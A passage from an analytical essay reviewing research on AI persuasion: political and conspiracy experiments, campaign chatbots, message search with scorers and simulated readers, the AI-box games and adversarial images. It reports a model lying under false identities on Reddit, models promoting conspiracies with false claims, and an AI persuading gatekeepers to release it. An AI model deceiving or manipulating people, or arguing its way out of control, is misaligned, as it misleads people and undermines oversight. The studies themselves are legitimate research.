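The models' remaining effect of 1.9 points is probably not zero, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 3.3. The remaining human effect could well be zero. In the donation experiment, readers received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

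So a single conversation with a very persuasive model does little to most people's views in the long run. A small effect does seem to last for months, and it probably wouldn't if readers in the original study had only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. However, the follow-up wasn't part of the registered plan, and many of the original readers didn't take part.

### Other experiments

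Earlier comparisons found no overall advantage for models. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a negligible difference of 0.02 standard deviations between models and people. But results varied across the studies much more than chance would explain, and the studies tested very different kinds of persuasion. Seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message, and five of those used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the average is weak evidence about how persuasive a current model is in conversation.

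One of the seven already pointed the other way. Schoenegger and colleagues ran a quiz in which persuaders tried to steer quiz takers towards particular answers, and the quiz takers earned more if they answered correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than humans who were paid to do well, whether it was steering quiz takers towards right answers or wrong ones.

Models move people less on subjects that people already know well. A group that included David Rand and Gordon Pennycook had chatbots argue for candidates in the 2024 US election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), a model that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, roughly four times the effect of political advertising. Rand told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect". The shift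 was less than a third of the one models produced on UK policies, probably because most Americans had made up their minds about Donald Trump long before they used the chatbot.

Conversation may also matter less than it seems. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) reports experiments in which tailored messages and long exchanges with a chatbot persuaded people no better than one basic argument. If tailoring adds so little, models are not yet doing what Altman feared, which was finding the right text for each person.

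Conspiracy theories are a harder test, because believers often have answers ready. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* that talking with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 20% on average. Linch notes that the effect was still there two months later. The journal has since attached an expression of concern to the paper. Phelan, who summarised the notice for the journal's publisher, explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* adds that the researchers reanalysed the data and say their findings stand. The 20% figure is probably about right, but one from an independent group would be better.

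A later study tested whether models can also talk people into conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a theory and had a model argue for or against it. The models could raise or lower belief in the theory, and across several leading models the true side had no consistent advantage. People rated the model that promoted the conspiracy as more informative than the one that argued against it. The promoting model became much less persuasive when the researchers told it to use only accurate information, and reading a correction afterwards undid its effect. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote a conspiracy.

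Here the same method worked for a claim and for its denial, so it isn't limited to true conclusions. But it is far from universally compelling, because it moved beliefs only part of the way, and the people it moved had started out unsure.

### How many people changed sides

Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the people who began by opposing a policy and ended up supporting it. Among opponents, 48% switched after talking with a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human persuader, depending on the group. Nearly half is a remarkable result for a conversation of about 15 minutes, but slightly more than half of the opponents who talked with a model still did not end up supporting the policy.

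The 48% is also based on a weaker standard than the acceptance a universally compelling argument would need. If support means a rating above 50, a reader who moves from 45 to 55 counts as having changed sides, although neither rating expresses much conviction. Some readers near the middle would give a slightly different rating the second time even without any persuasion. The models also had an advantage because they could adapt to each reader instead of writing one text for everyone.

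An average effect can't show how many people moved or how far each one did. If 100 readers move 14 points on average, all of them may have moved 14 points, or 20 may have moved 70 points while the other 80 didn't move at all. A difference like this appeared in the conspiracy experiments, where models could raise belief as well as lower it, but arguing against a theory produced more large changes.

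Comparing two groups puts some limits on what happened to individuals. The models converted 16.5 percentage points more of the opponents than the human persuaders did, which puts the human figure at about 31.5%. Suppose that a share $x$ of opponents would change sides for a model but not for a person. Then

$$48\%-31.5\%\;\le\;x\;\le\;48\%.$$

The share is smallest if a model could also convert everyone a person could. It is largest if models and people convert entirely different readers. Hackenburg and colleagues can't determine where in this range the share falls, because no reader can have a first conversation with both a model and a person.

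For the same reason, the readers who didn't change sides may still be persuadable. Each met one persuader, with one strategy, for a few minutes. Some might have been persuaded by a different argument, or by the same one from a friend. The experiments show that this method persuades far fewer people than nearly everyone, but they don't rule out another method that would come close.

The readers had also agreed to take part and were paid about £12 an hour. People who would never sign up to discuss politics with a stranger might be harder to move, and "nearly every human" includes them.

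### Outside the laboratory

In the real world, a persuader first has to find readers. In the 2026 US midterms, some campaigns used chatbots that can hold thousands of text conversations with voters in a day. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who called himself "personally pretty against AI" but used the chatbots as another way to make people feel listened to.

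Few voters replied. A partner at Vector Political, which sells such chatbots, told NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that 5% to 10% of people respond, and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. His other figures suggest a lower rate, since the company's 2.5 million texts led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts, though some voters may have received several. In a Wisconsin Supreme Court race, a group texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided, and a little over 10,000, or about 1%, replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. Tadepalli quotes a similar rate of 1.7% from another campaign.

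Suppose that 1% of voters reply and that every one of them moves by the full 13.9 points. The average shift among all the voters who received a text is then

$$0.01\times13.9\approx0.14\text{ points}.$$

Even this estimate is generous, because most people who reply soon stop replying. If the effect faded as it did in the UK experiments, only about 0.02 points would remain after some months. A shift of 0.14 points could still decide a very close race, but no opinion poll would detect it.

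PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* also says that the main limit on political chatbots at present is the difficulty of getting people to engage. Cheaper or cleverer messages don't remove this limit if people delete them unread.

Repetition might make up for small effects, since people who use an assistant every day could be exposed to its persuasion hundreds of times. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested this on registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. The researchers emailed 4.97 million people and enrolled 4,423, fewer than one in a thousand. During the treatment period, participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations on the study's platform. Eight weeks of covert persuasion changed their political views very little. A model that has to hide its purpose probably can't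 fill every reply with arguments for one side, so each conversation may have been much less persuasive than one in the UK experiments. But the result is evidence against the idea that small nudges from an assistant quickly add up.

Tadepalli looks for larger effects and finds none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertising in the midterms, about 90% of it on the Republican side. If the ads had worked, he argues, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. He also notes that none of the first five foreign influence operations OpenAI reported among ChatGPT users scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many of them had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

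This is good evidence against a huge effect, but weak evidence against a modest one. Polls miss by several points for many reasons, and an AI-generated advert is very different from a fifteen-minute conversation. The known influence operations are those OpenAI caught, and successful ones might be better hidden. Tadepalli's explanation of the gap is more convincing. People in an experiment have agreed to read what the model writes, whereas a canvasser first has to get people to listen. He also suspects that people who volunteer for experiments don't hold their views very strongly.

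In the most striking success outside the laboratory, a team from Zurich secretly let a model post on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. The researchers should not have attempted this, but Linch reports that the model's anonymous accounts did better at changing people's views than about 98% of real users. OpenAI had earlier put GPT-4o at about the 78th percentile, based on contractors' ratings of arguments it wrote in the style of the forum. Linch takes the difference as a sign that ordinary experiments underestimate how persuasive models are. He was struck even more by how easily the model lied, posing as a rape victim, as a trauma counsellor and as a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

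The Zurich team abandoned the study after a backlash. The forum's readers didn't know they were in an experiment, which makes their reactions more natural, but they had come there to hear opposing views. The percentile compares the model with other commenters, most of whom may persuade hardly anyone, so a model could reach the 98th percentile and still fail to persuade most readers.

Linch estimates that current AI is overall somewhere between a median person and a median professional at persuasion. This is well below what the UK experiments suggest, though Linch accepts that models won those contests. The difference comes partly from Linch's broader definition of persuasion, which includes holding people's attention, building relationships, shaping what a whole community takes for granted and inventing ideologies, none of which fits into a short text chat. Linch also gives more weight to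 how little AI persuasion seems to achieve in the world than to the experiments, while admitting moderate uncertainty.

That weighting seems right for forecasting what AI will do to an election, but less so for judging what happens once someone is reading. Low response rates show that chatbots are bad at getting strangers to start a conversation, yet many people already start one with an AI every day. The eight-week experiment is more relevant to those people, and it found little effect.

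### The AI-box games

The experiments mostly tested people with moderate views in short conversations, but an older set of games tested people who were sure nothing could persuade them. In 2002, Yudkowsky was arguing with people who thought a dangerous AI would be harmless if its builders locked it in a computer and only talked to it. He offered to play the AI in a text conversation of at least two hours. The other player, the gatekeeper, had to keep talking with him but could win by refusing to let him out. Yudkowsky couldn't offer real money or favours in return.

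He won the first two games. He later played three more for stakes of thousands of dollars, winning one and losing two. Both sides had agreed to keep the conversations secret, so nobody else knows what he said.

Yudkowsky's three wins against confident opponents are surprising, and they should make anyone less sure of their own resistance. But the games are very weak as measurements. With three successes in five attempts, a 95% confidence interval for his success rate runs from about 15% to 95%. The gatekeepers were volunteers from a small circle of people interested in AI, and some may have found the arguments about AI unusually gripping. The gatekeepers who lost only typed, in a game, that the AI was free, which is very different from releasing a real one. A gatekeeper might type that because he was tired, or because he thought a win for Yudkowsky would make people take the danger more seriously.

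The main weakness of the games as evidence about arguments is that the transcripts are secret. Without them, no one can tell whether Yudkowsky had a strong general argument, a different approach for each opponent, or just a great deal of persistence. His two losses show that whatever he used did not work on everyone, even among people who volunteer to play. Researchers could now run the game with a language model as the prisoner and several hundred gatekeepers who stand to lose real money, and publish the transcripts. They could then measure what proportion of gatekeepers released the model and see which arguments came before a release.

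## How much does searching over messages add to persuasion?

The persuaders in most of those experiments wrote one reply at a time and sent it. A program could instead write a thousand replies, predict how well each would work and send the best. How much this adds depends on how much the replies differ in effect, how well the program can tell which are better, and how many it writes.

### The best of n texts

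Call the average number of points by which a text moves its readers the text's effect. Suppose that the effects of a persuader's candidate texts follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. A scorer, which may be a person or a program, predicts each effect, and its predictions have a correlation of $r$ with the true effects. The true effect of a text is then

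$$T=m+s\left(rZ+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,W\right),$$

where $Z$ is the scorer's prediction in standard units and $W$ is everything the scorer misses. Choosing the highest prediction out of $n$ raises $Z$ from 0 to $e_n$ on average, where $e_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. It does nothing to $W$, which still averages 0. The search therefore gains

$$r\times s\times e_n.$$

The value of $e_n$ is about 1.6 for 12 candidates, 3.2 for 1,000 and 4.9 for a million. With $s=2$ points, the gains are:

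| Candidates | $r=0.2$ | $r=0.5$ | $r=1$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 9.7 |

Each additional candidate message adds less than the one before. Going from 12 candidates to a million only triples the gain, and a perfect scorer choosing among 12 candidates does about as well as a mediocre one ($r=0.5$) choosing among 1,000.

Tests of campaign ads give some idea of how large $s$ is. Before the 2018 and 2020 US elections, Democratic campaigns and their allies tested hundreds of video ads on online panels. In 2018 the average ad raised support for its candidate by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, and after allowing for chance, the ads' effects had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. In 2020 the standard deviation was 0.5 points for congressional and other lower races and 0.3 for the presidential race. With $s=0.3$, even choosing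 the best of a million ads would gain only about 1.5 points over the average ad.

An $s$ of two points is therefore generous for ads, but it may be too low for conversations. The standard deviation of the ads' effects was typically about half their average effect. If the effects of conversations that move people 9 points vary in the same proportion, $s$ is between 4 and 5, and the gains in the table more than double.

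Campaigns had to test these ads to find out which worked better. The ads were not reliably more persuasive when they had a negative tone, gave new facts about the candidate or used an ordinary voter as the speaker, and what helped in one election often failed in the next.

### A scorer that picks the replies

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that tried this kind of search in real conversations, covering 19 models and 707 political issues. The preprint reports 76,977 participants, all UK adults, while the version in *Science* reports 42,357. Participants rated their agreement with a political stance, chatted for about nine minutes with a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again.

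The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reader's belief would change. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and this scorer selected the one to send.

Searching over messages added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of two open models, whose weights anyone can download. The smaller one went from about 6 points to about 9, matching OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. Frontier models, the most advanced of the time, gained much less: nothing in the second experiment, where the scorer chose from 12 replies, and 0.8 points in the third, where it chose from 20. Their weighted average gain was about 0.6 points.

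Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that frontier models write more consistent replies, which leaves the scorer less variation to choose from and makes $s$ smaller in the formula. The scorer also chose only among replies written under the same instructions, so a search across different instructions might increase persuasion more.

If the gains at each turn add up over a conversation, the total still grows in proportion to $e_n$. With a million candidates per turn, the gain would rise from 2.3 points to about 7 for the open models, and from 0.8 to about 2 for the frontier models in the third experiment. Both estimates depend on the scorer judging extreme replies as accurately as ordinary ones, which is doubtful.

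Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate chosen examples. Using it on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment added only 0.3 points, which could be chance. One possible reason is that each conversation had only one reader, so some may have ranked near the top because that reader was easy to persuade. The model would learn nothing useful by imitating those conversations.

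### Bigger models, better instructions and less accuracy

The choice of replies was only one of the things that Hackenburg and colleagues varied.

| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---:|
| Scorer picks replies, open models | 2.3 |
| Scorer picks replies, frontier models | 0.6 |
| Ten times the computing power in pre-training | 1.6 |
| Instruction to give facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
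| Information about the reader | 0.4 |

The estimate for computing power comes mainly from open models that the researchers all trained for conversation in the same way. Among models that companies had trained by their own methods, size had no reliable effect. The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, although both were probably much larger. The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, so the 3.5-point difference between them must come from post-training. OpenAI hasn't published the details of that training.

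The researchers tested eight instructions. The most effective was to provide facts and evidence, which produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Telling the model to appeal to the reader's moral values, or to draw out the reader's views before arguing, worked worse than the plain instruction. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

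Many of the additional claims were false. About 81% of all the models' claims were accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts and evidence. The newer version was also 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older one. Letting the scorer choose replies lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points.

The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model that has to quickly produce many claims gets more of them wrong, and a scorer that predicts only belief change doesn't check whether they are true.

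Finally, the researchers used a program to predict which combinations of model, instructions, training and personal information would persuade best, and examined the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. The program made each prediction without using that conversation's own result, so that conversations wouldn't be selected for luck. The average effect in those 500 conversations was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 overall. Among people who had disagreed with the stance, it was 26.5 points, compared with 15.2. The models made about 22 claims per conversation instead of 6, and 30% of them were inaccurate instead of 16%.

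Searching over whole set-ups added about 6.5 points, much more than choosing among replies did. These tests used models from 2025, and the models that beat champion debaters a year later were already getting about 14 points without a scorer. Nothing in the results suggests that a slightly harder search would raise the effect from 16 points to 50.

### Training on preferred arguments

A persuader can also search in advance, by training a model on pairs of arguments in which one was more persuasive than the other. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, tested whether this adds anything to supervised fine-tuning. They took a small open model trained on conspiracy texts, fine-tuned it on persuasive arguments, then trained it further on pairs, a step known as preference optimisation. They randomly assigned 835 Americans to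 read texts from the model after one of these three stages, from GPT-4 or from a neutral source. The texts covered ten issues, such as statehood for Puerto Rico.

The model fine-tuned on persuasive arguments changed attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than the conspiracy-trained model did. Preference optimisation added another 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero.

But with about 175 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly 0.2 standard deviations either way, so the study could have missed a modest gain. The pairs also came from the same collection of arguments as the fine-tuning examples, so the model may have had little left to learn from them. When Dalmiere and colleagues compared training settings, they used another model to check the output for coherence, not persuasiveness. They hadn't registered their plan in advance.

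Two differences could explain why this result seems to contradict the UK experiments, where imitation failed and the scorer worked. The UK models could already hold a conversation before the researchers gave them persuasive examples, while the conspiracy-trained model had more to learn about arguing a case. The scorer also chose from new replies at every turn, whereas preference optimisation learned from a fixed set of old arguments. The result is evidence that reusing the same data adds little, but it is weaker evidence about what a larger search would find.

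GPT-4's texts were no more persuasive than the neutral ones, even though GPT-4 had instructions to persuade and a profile of each reader. This is hard to reconcile with the large effects in other experiments, but reading a short text is different from having a conversation. In the UK experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it wrote.

### Choosing a text for each reader

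A text's effect on one reader is its average effect plus a part specific to that reader. Giving everyone the text that works best on average uses only the first part, and personalisation tries to use the second. Personalisation gains little if readers respond to texts in much the same way, or if they respond very differently but the persuader can't predict how.

Hackenburg and colleagues tried three kinds of personalisation. They told the model what the reader thought about the issue and why, fine-tuned models on conversations that included details such as age, education and party, and gave those details to the scorer. On average, personalisation added 0.4 points, and no method added more than one point.

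Earlier results looked more impressive. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), cited by Dalmiere and colleagues, found that GPT-4 with personal information had 81% higher odds of persuading someone than a human without it. But that comparison changes both the persuader and the information, so we can't attribute the whole difference to personalisation. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), people rated political messages that matched their ideology as more persuasive. The effect on donations was small, about \$2 out of \$100 for a one-standard-deviation difference in how liberal someone was.

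Advertising shows a similar pattern. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), people chose between ads by a model and ads by human experts. When both ads were tailored to the reader's personality, people chose the model's ad 51.1% of the time, which is no better than a tie. When the ads used general appeals, such as authority or popularity, they chose it 59.1% of the time, so the model did well without knowing the reader. Both figures compare a model with people, and they measure which ad people preferred, not whether it changed their minds.

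None of this refutes Altman's worry, since the right text may exist for each person even if nobody yet knows how to pick it out.

### Running out of readers

The simplest way to raise $r$ is to test the candidates on people. A single reader's reaction is a poor guide, because people's ratings change for all sorts of reasons. Suppose that individual reactions to the same text have a standard deviation of 20 points, and that the candidates' true effects again have a standard deviation of 2. If $k$ people read each text, the correlation between the measured and true effects is

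$$r=\frac{2}{\sqrt{4+400/k}}.$$

A persuader who can afford 12,000 readers has to decide how many texts to test on them.

| Texts | Readers per text | $r$ | Gain (points) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 | 1,000 | 0.95 | 3.1 |
| 120 | 100 | 0.71 | 3.6 |
| 1,200 | 10 | 0.30 | 2.0 |
| 12,000 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.8 |

If the persuader tests too many texts, the winning text wins mostly because it happened to get the most persuadable readers. Writing a million texts is easy compared with testing them, which would take 100 million readings at 100 readers per text.

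A trained scorer reduces the problem because it can apply what it learned from one conversation to others. But the UK scorer needed more than 56,000 conversations to gain a few points, and if persuasion works as it does in campaign ads, some of what it learned will go out of date. People who build persuaders therefore use simulated readers, which are language models that play the part of people and answer in seconds, without fatigue.

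### How well simulated readers predict people

Simulated readers are good at predicting averages. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how representative samples of Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions of 476 effects correlated at 0.85 with the actual effects and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions. The later version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, points out that memory can't fully explain this, since GPT-4's training data ended before many of the studies came out.

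The correlation of 0.85 comes from comparing very different experiments, whereas a persuader compares a thousand versions of one argument, which are much more alike. If the standard deviation of their true effects is a quarter of that in the archive, and GPT-4's errors stay the same size, the correlation falls to about 0.37. The simulation would still help the persuader choose between versions, but less than it would with a correlation of 0.85.

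Simulations are worse at predicting individuals. A "digital twin" is a model given a lot of information about one real person so that it can answer as she would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), the twins' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those of the people they represented, and were modestly more accurate than those of a model given no information about the person. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, likewise found that twins can reproduce average effects while revealing little about which people differ from the average. Newer models and richer information didn't reliably fix this. A persuader who relied on such twins would have trouble finding the right text for each reader, which may partly explain why personalisation has gained so little.

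Training on more human data helps models predict people's responses. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues collected 2.9 million responses from about 400,000 people in 210 experiments. A model fine-tuned on these responses matched the spread of people's answers in unseen studies 36% better. A scorer has to rank similar texts correctly, which is a slightly different task.

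Researchers already train persuaders on simulated readers, as Cheng and You did with their small model. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, made the readers more varied. They used evidence from old London criminal trials to train small models as prosecutors arguing before simulated judges. Some judges updated correctly, while others clung to their first opinion or overreacted to new evidence. Prosecutors trained on the varied judges changed beliefs 2.5% to 12% more than those trained only on correct updaters, even when the judge was GPT-5-mini. Both studies tested persuasion only on models, so neither shows how much of the gain would carry over to people.

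### When the search finds the scorer's mistakes

A search can select a text because it is persuasive or because the scorer overrates it. Suppose a scorer adds random error to each text's true effect, with $r=0.5$ and $s=2$. It will predict that the highest-scoring of 1,000 texts is about 13 points better than average, but the text will be only 3.2 points better, so three-quarters of the predicted gain is error.

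The persuader still gains 3.2 points. Under a normal distribution, the true gain keeps rising as the search gets larger, although the scorer always overestimates it. The search can start to do harm if the scorer occasionally makes enormous errors. Suppose one text in 10,000 has an oddity that makes the scorer predict a huge effect, although the text is no better than average. A search that finds such a text will always choose it.

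| Candidates | Chance of meeting an oddity | True gain (points) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 | 0.1% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.4 |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | 0 |

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton treated one reward model's scores as the truth and trained other models to imitate it. As they searched harder for texts that the imitations scored highly, the original model's scores for those texts first rose and then fell, an effect researchers call over-optimisation.

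Choosing among 12 or 20 replies is probably too mild a search to cause this, but choosing among a million might. Simulated readers are especially risky to use as scorers, because some inputs have large effects on models for reasons unrelated to what the words mean to a person. A careful persuader would test the winning messages on real people and retrain the scorer whenever it was wrong, but the shortage of readers would again limit this testing.

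### Rare texts of great power

These results limit what search can achieve only if the effects of texts have thin tails, meaning that extreme effects are as rare as a bell curve implies. Under a bell curve with $s=2$, a text 40 points better than average would be 20 standard deviations above the mean. Fewer than one text in $10^{88}$ would be that good, so no search would find one.

With heavy tails, extreme effects are more common than under a bell curve. If the share of texts with an effect above $x$ falls in proportion to $1/x^3$, the best of a million texts is typically about ten times as powerful as the best of a thousand, compared with one and a half times under a bell curve. This growth can't continue forever, because a reader who starts at 50 on a 100-point scale can't rise by more than 50 points. That limit doesn't rule out a universally compelling text, which would only have to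 move nearly everyone to the top of the scale.

The experiments could easily have missed such a text. They tested ordinary replies from a language model and ads that a campaign thought worth filming. If one conversation in a million contained an overwhelming argument, the 91,000 persuasive conversations in the UK experiments would have had only about a 9% chance of including one. If one did appear, it would have changed a single reader's view by a large amount, and nobody would have found that remarkable.

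There is some reason to expect the distribution of persuasive effects across messages to have thin tails. If a text persuades by adding up many small contributions, such as a third of a point per claim, the totals will tend to form a bell curve. But relying on this is risky. Testing Szegedy and colleagues' image classifier only with random noise would have led to a serious underestimate of how much a directed search could change its output.

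A directed search can also gain more than the best-of-$n$ formula predicts, even if tails are thin. A persuader could take the best of 12 texts, write 12 variations on it, keep the best of those and repeat. If each new batch centres on the last winner and varies as much as the first batch did, ten rounds gain ten times as much as one, or about $16\,rs$. Choosing once from 120 texts drawn like the first batch gains only about $2.6\,rs$. In practice, the gains would shrink as improvements became harder to find, but only an experiment could show how soon.

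### Looking for one

An experiment to find a rare, powerful text would need far more varied candidates than the usual instructions produce, and it would need to discard most of them quickly. Researchers could run five rounds, showing each remaining text to two new people per round and discarding it unless their average change was at least 20 points above the norm. If individual reactions have a standard deviation of 20 points, each round would keep about 8% of ordinary texts and 92% of texts that are truly 40 points better than average. Starting from a million candidates, the five rounds would take about 2.2 million readings. A text that powerful would have about a two-thirds chance of surviving all five, and about three ordinary texts would survive by luck. A final test on a few hundred new readers would easily tell them apart.

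That is expensive but possible, especially if each person reads several texts. Finding nothing would also be informative, but only about the kinds of text searched, and it would not rule out a text that occurs once in a billion. To look for a master key, researchers would also have to attach each candidate to many conclusions, including opposite ones, and keep only the candidates that worked for every conclusion.

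Researchers would also want to compare searches of different sizes. If the winning messages' effect on new readers grows no faster than $e_n$ as the search gets larger, thin tails are a reasonable description over the range tested. A sudden jump in the effect would suggest that the tails are not thin.

The most realistic versions of this experiment would be unethical, because researchers shouldn't secretly try to change how people vote, whether they take their medicine or whether they think life is worth living. Hackenburg and colleagues had approval from ethics boards, obtained consent and told participants afterwards what the study was about. Those safeguards work for ordinary arguments, and in the conspiracy experiments a correction undid the damage. They are less reassuring when researchers are looking for a text that people can't resist, because a correction may not work on someone who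 has just read it. It is also unclear what people agree to when they consent to read such a text.

Researchers could use claims that don't matter, such as whether a jar holds more than 400 beans, and pay people for correct answers, giving them a reason to resist persuasion. They could also agree in advance to stop if any text did unexpectedly well, and to keep that text private. But because people care little about the jar, a text that could convince nearly everyone about it might still fail on a subject they care about, and testing that would mean running the experiment that would be unethical.

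## Can inputs optimised on a model of people steer human perception and choice?

Testing a million texts on people takes millions of readings. Scientists who study vision and decision-making also have too few human subjects to test every input, so they fit a model to people's responses, search for inputs that make the model give a chosen response, and show people only the best ones. Persuaders who test messages on simulated readers use much the same method, but pictures and simple games are easier to control than messages, so it is clearer what the search has achieved.

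With a neural network as the model, the search doesn't have to try inputs blindly. Suppose a network gives a photograph $x$ some probability $M(x)$ of showing a cat. A program can calculate, for every pixel, whether brightening it slightly would raise or lower that probability. It then changes all the pixels a little in the helpful direction and repeats, while keeping the total change $\delta$ below a limit $\epsilon$:

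$$\max_{\delta}\;M(x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|\le\epsilon.$$

Szegedy and colleagues used this kind of search to make images that a network misclassified as ostriches. Whether such images also affect people depends on whether people share the network's weaknesses.

### Pictures altered to look like something else

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) searched for changes to pictures that fooled ten networks at once, because a picture that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They also blurred the networks' input towards the edges, as the human eye does. Thirty-eight people then saw each picture for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by a burst of random patterns, and chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog".

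People made more mistakes when the changes pushed a picture of a cat towards "dog" than when the researchers added the same changes upside down. The noise was equally strong in both versions, so noise alone doesn't explain the mistakes. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong labels. For example, they might see an aeroplane with changes that pushed it towards "dog". They chose the label the search had aimed at more often than chance. Without a time limit, the pictures generally didn't fool people.

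The effect was small. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report an experiment of the same design, also with 38 people. The changes raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down control. They then removed the time limit and made the changes much smaller. In one experiment, 389 people saw two copies of the same photograph, each altered towards a different wrong answer. For example, a participant might see two pictures of an omelette and have to say which was more like a cat.

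With the smallest changes, at most 2 steps per pixel value on a scale of 0 to 255, people chose the picture that the search had altered toward the answer on 52% of trials. A network not used in the search chose it on 85.3%. If a viewer follows the alteration on a share $q$ of trials and guesses on the rest, she agrees with it on $\tfrac12+\tfrac q2$ of them. By that measure, people followed the alteration 4% of the time and the network about 71%. Larger changes affected people more, but the average across all sizes was only 5 to 7 percentage points above chance. People made few mistakes when asked what a single altered picture showed.

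A bias of two percentage points is almost useless for steering one person, but it can matter in a crowd. If 1,000 people each independently have a 52% chance of giving the intended answer, the chance that a majority will give it is about 89%. Veerabadran and colleagues worry about this kind of use, and say nobody yet knows whether the changes that make an image look more like a cat could also make a politician look more trustworthy.

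### Do people see what the machine sees?

In 2019, Zhou and Firestone made a stronger claim about a different sort of picture, one that looks like an abstract pattern or television static to most people but that a network labels "volcano" or "electric guitar" with high confidence. They reported that about 90% of participants could work out the network's labels more often than chance.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that this figure was largely due to how agreement was counted. In the hardest test, people chose among 48 labels for each of 48 pictures. Everyone who matched the machine at least twice counted as agreeing with it, as did half of those who matched it once. People guessing at random would have scored about 45% on this measure. The average participant matched the machine on about 10%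 of pictures, compared with 2% expected from guessing, and none of the 335 participants matched it on at least half.

Even that modest agreement depended on which wrong answers people were offered. When Dujmović and colleagues offered the machine's label beside three random ones, people chose it 49.8% of the time. When the alternatives also suited the picture, people chose the machine's label only 28.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. For example, one picture that a network labelled "volcano" contained a glowing orange curve, which fits a volcano better than most things but also suits "lighter" and "table lamp". On a set of static-like pictures that the researchers made, people did no better than chance. Pictures that fooled at least nine networks out of ten were no easier for people to interpret.

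This is a good objection to the idea that people and networks see alike, but it doesn't refute the evidence for a small bias in ordinary photographs. Dujmović and colleagues accept that Elsayed and colleagues found a real effect, and Veerabadran and colleagues later found the effect with subtler changes and about ten times as many people per experiment.

### A better model finds larger effects

Some networks are better than others for finding picture changes that affect people. Researchers can train a network on altered pictures with the correct labels, so that small changes no longer make it mislabel them. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) used networks trained this way to search for changes, and tested the results on 119 people. Viewers saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal.

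With the largest image changes in the main tests, people failed to name the animal in the original photograph about 90% of the time. When the search targeted a particular wrong animal, people chose that animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes of the same size made using an ordinary network had almost no effect. Showing the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds made little difference, so the short exposure doesn't seem to explain the result.

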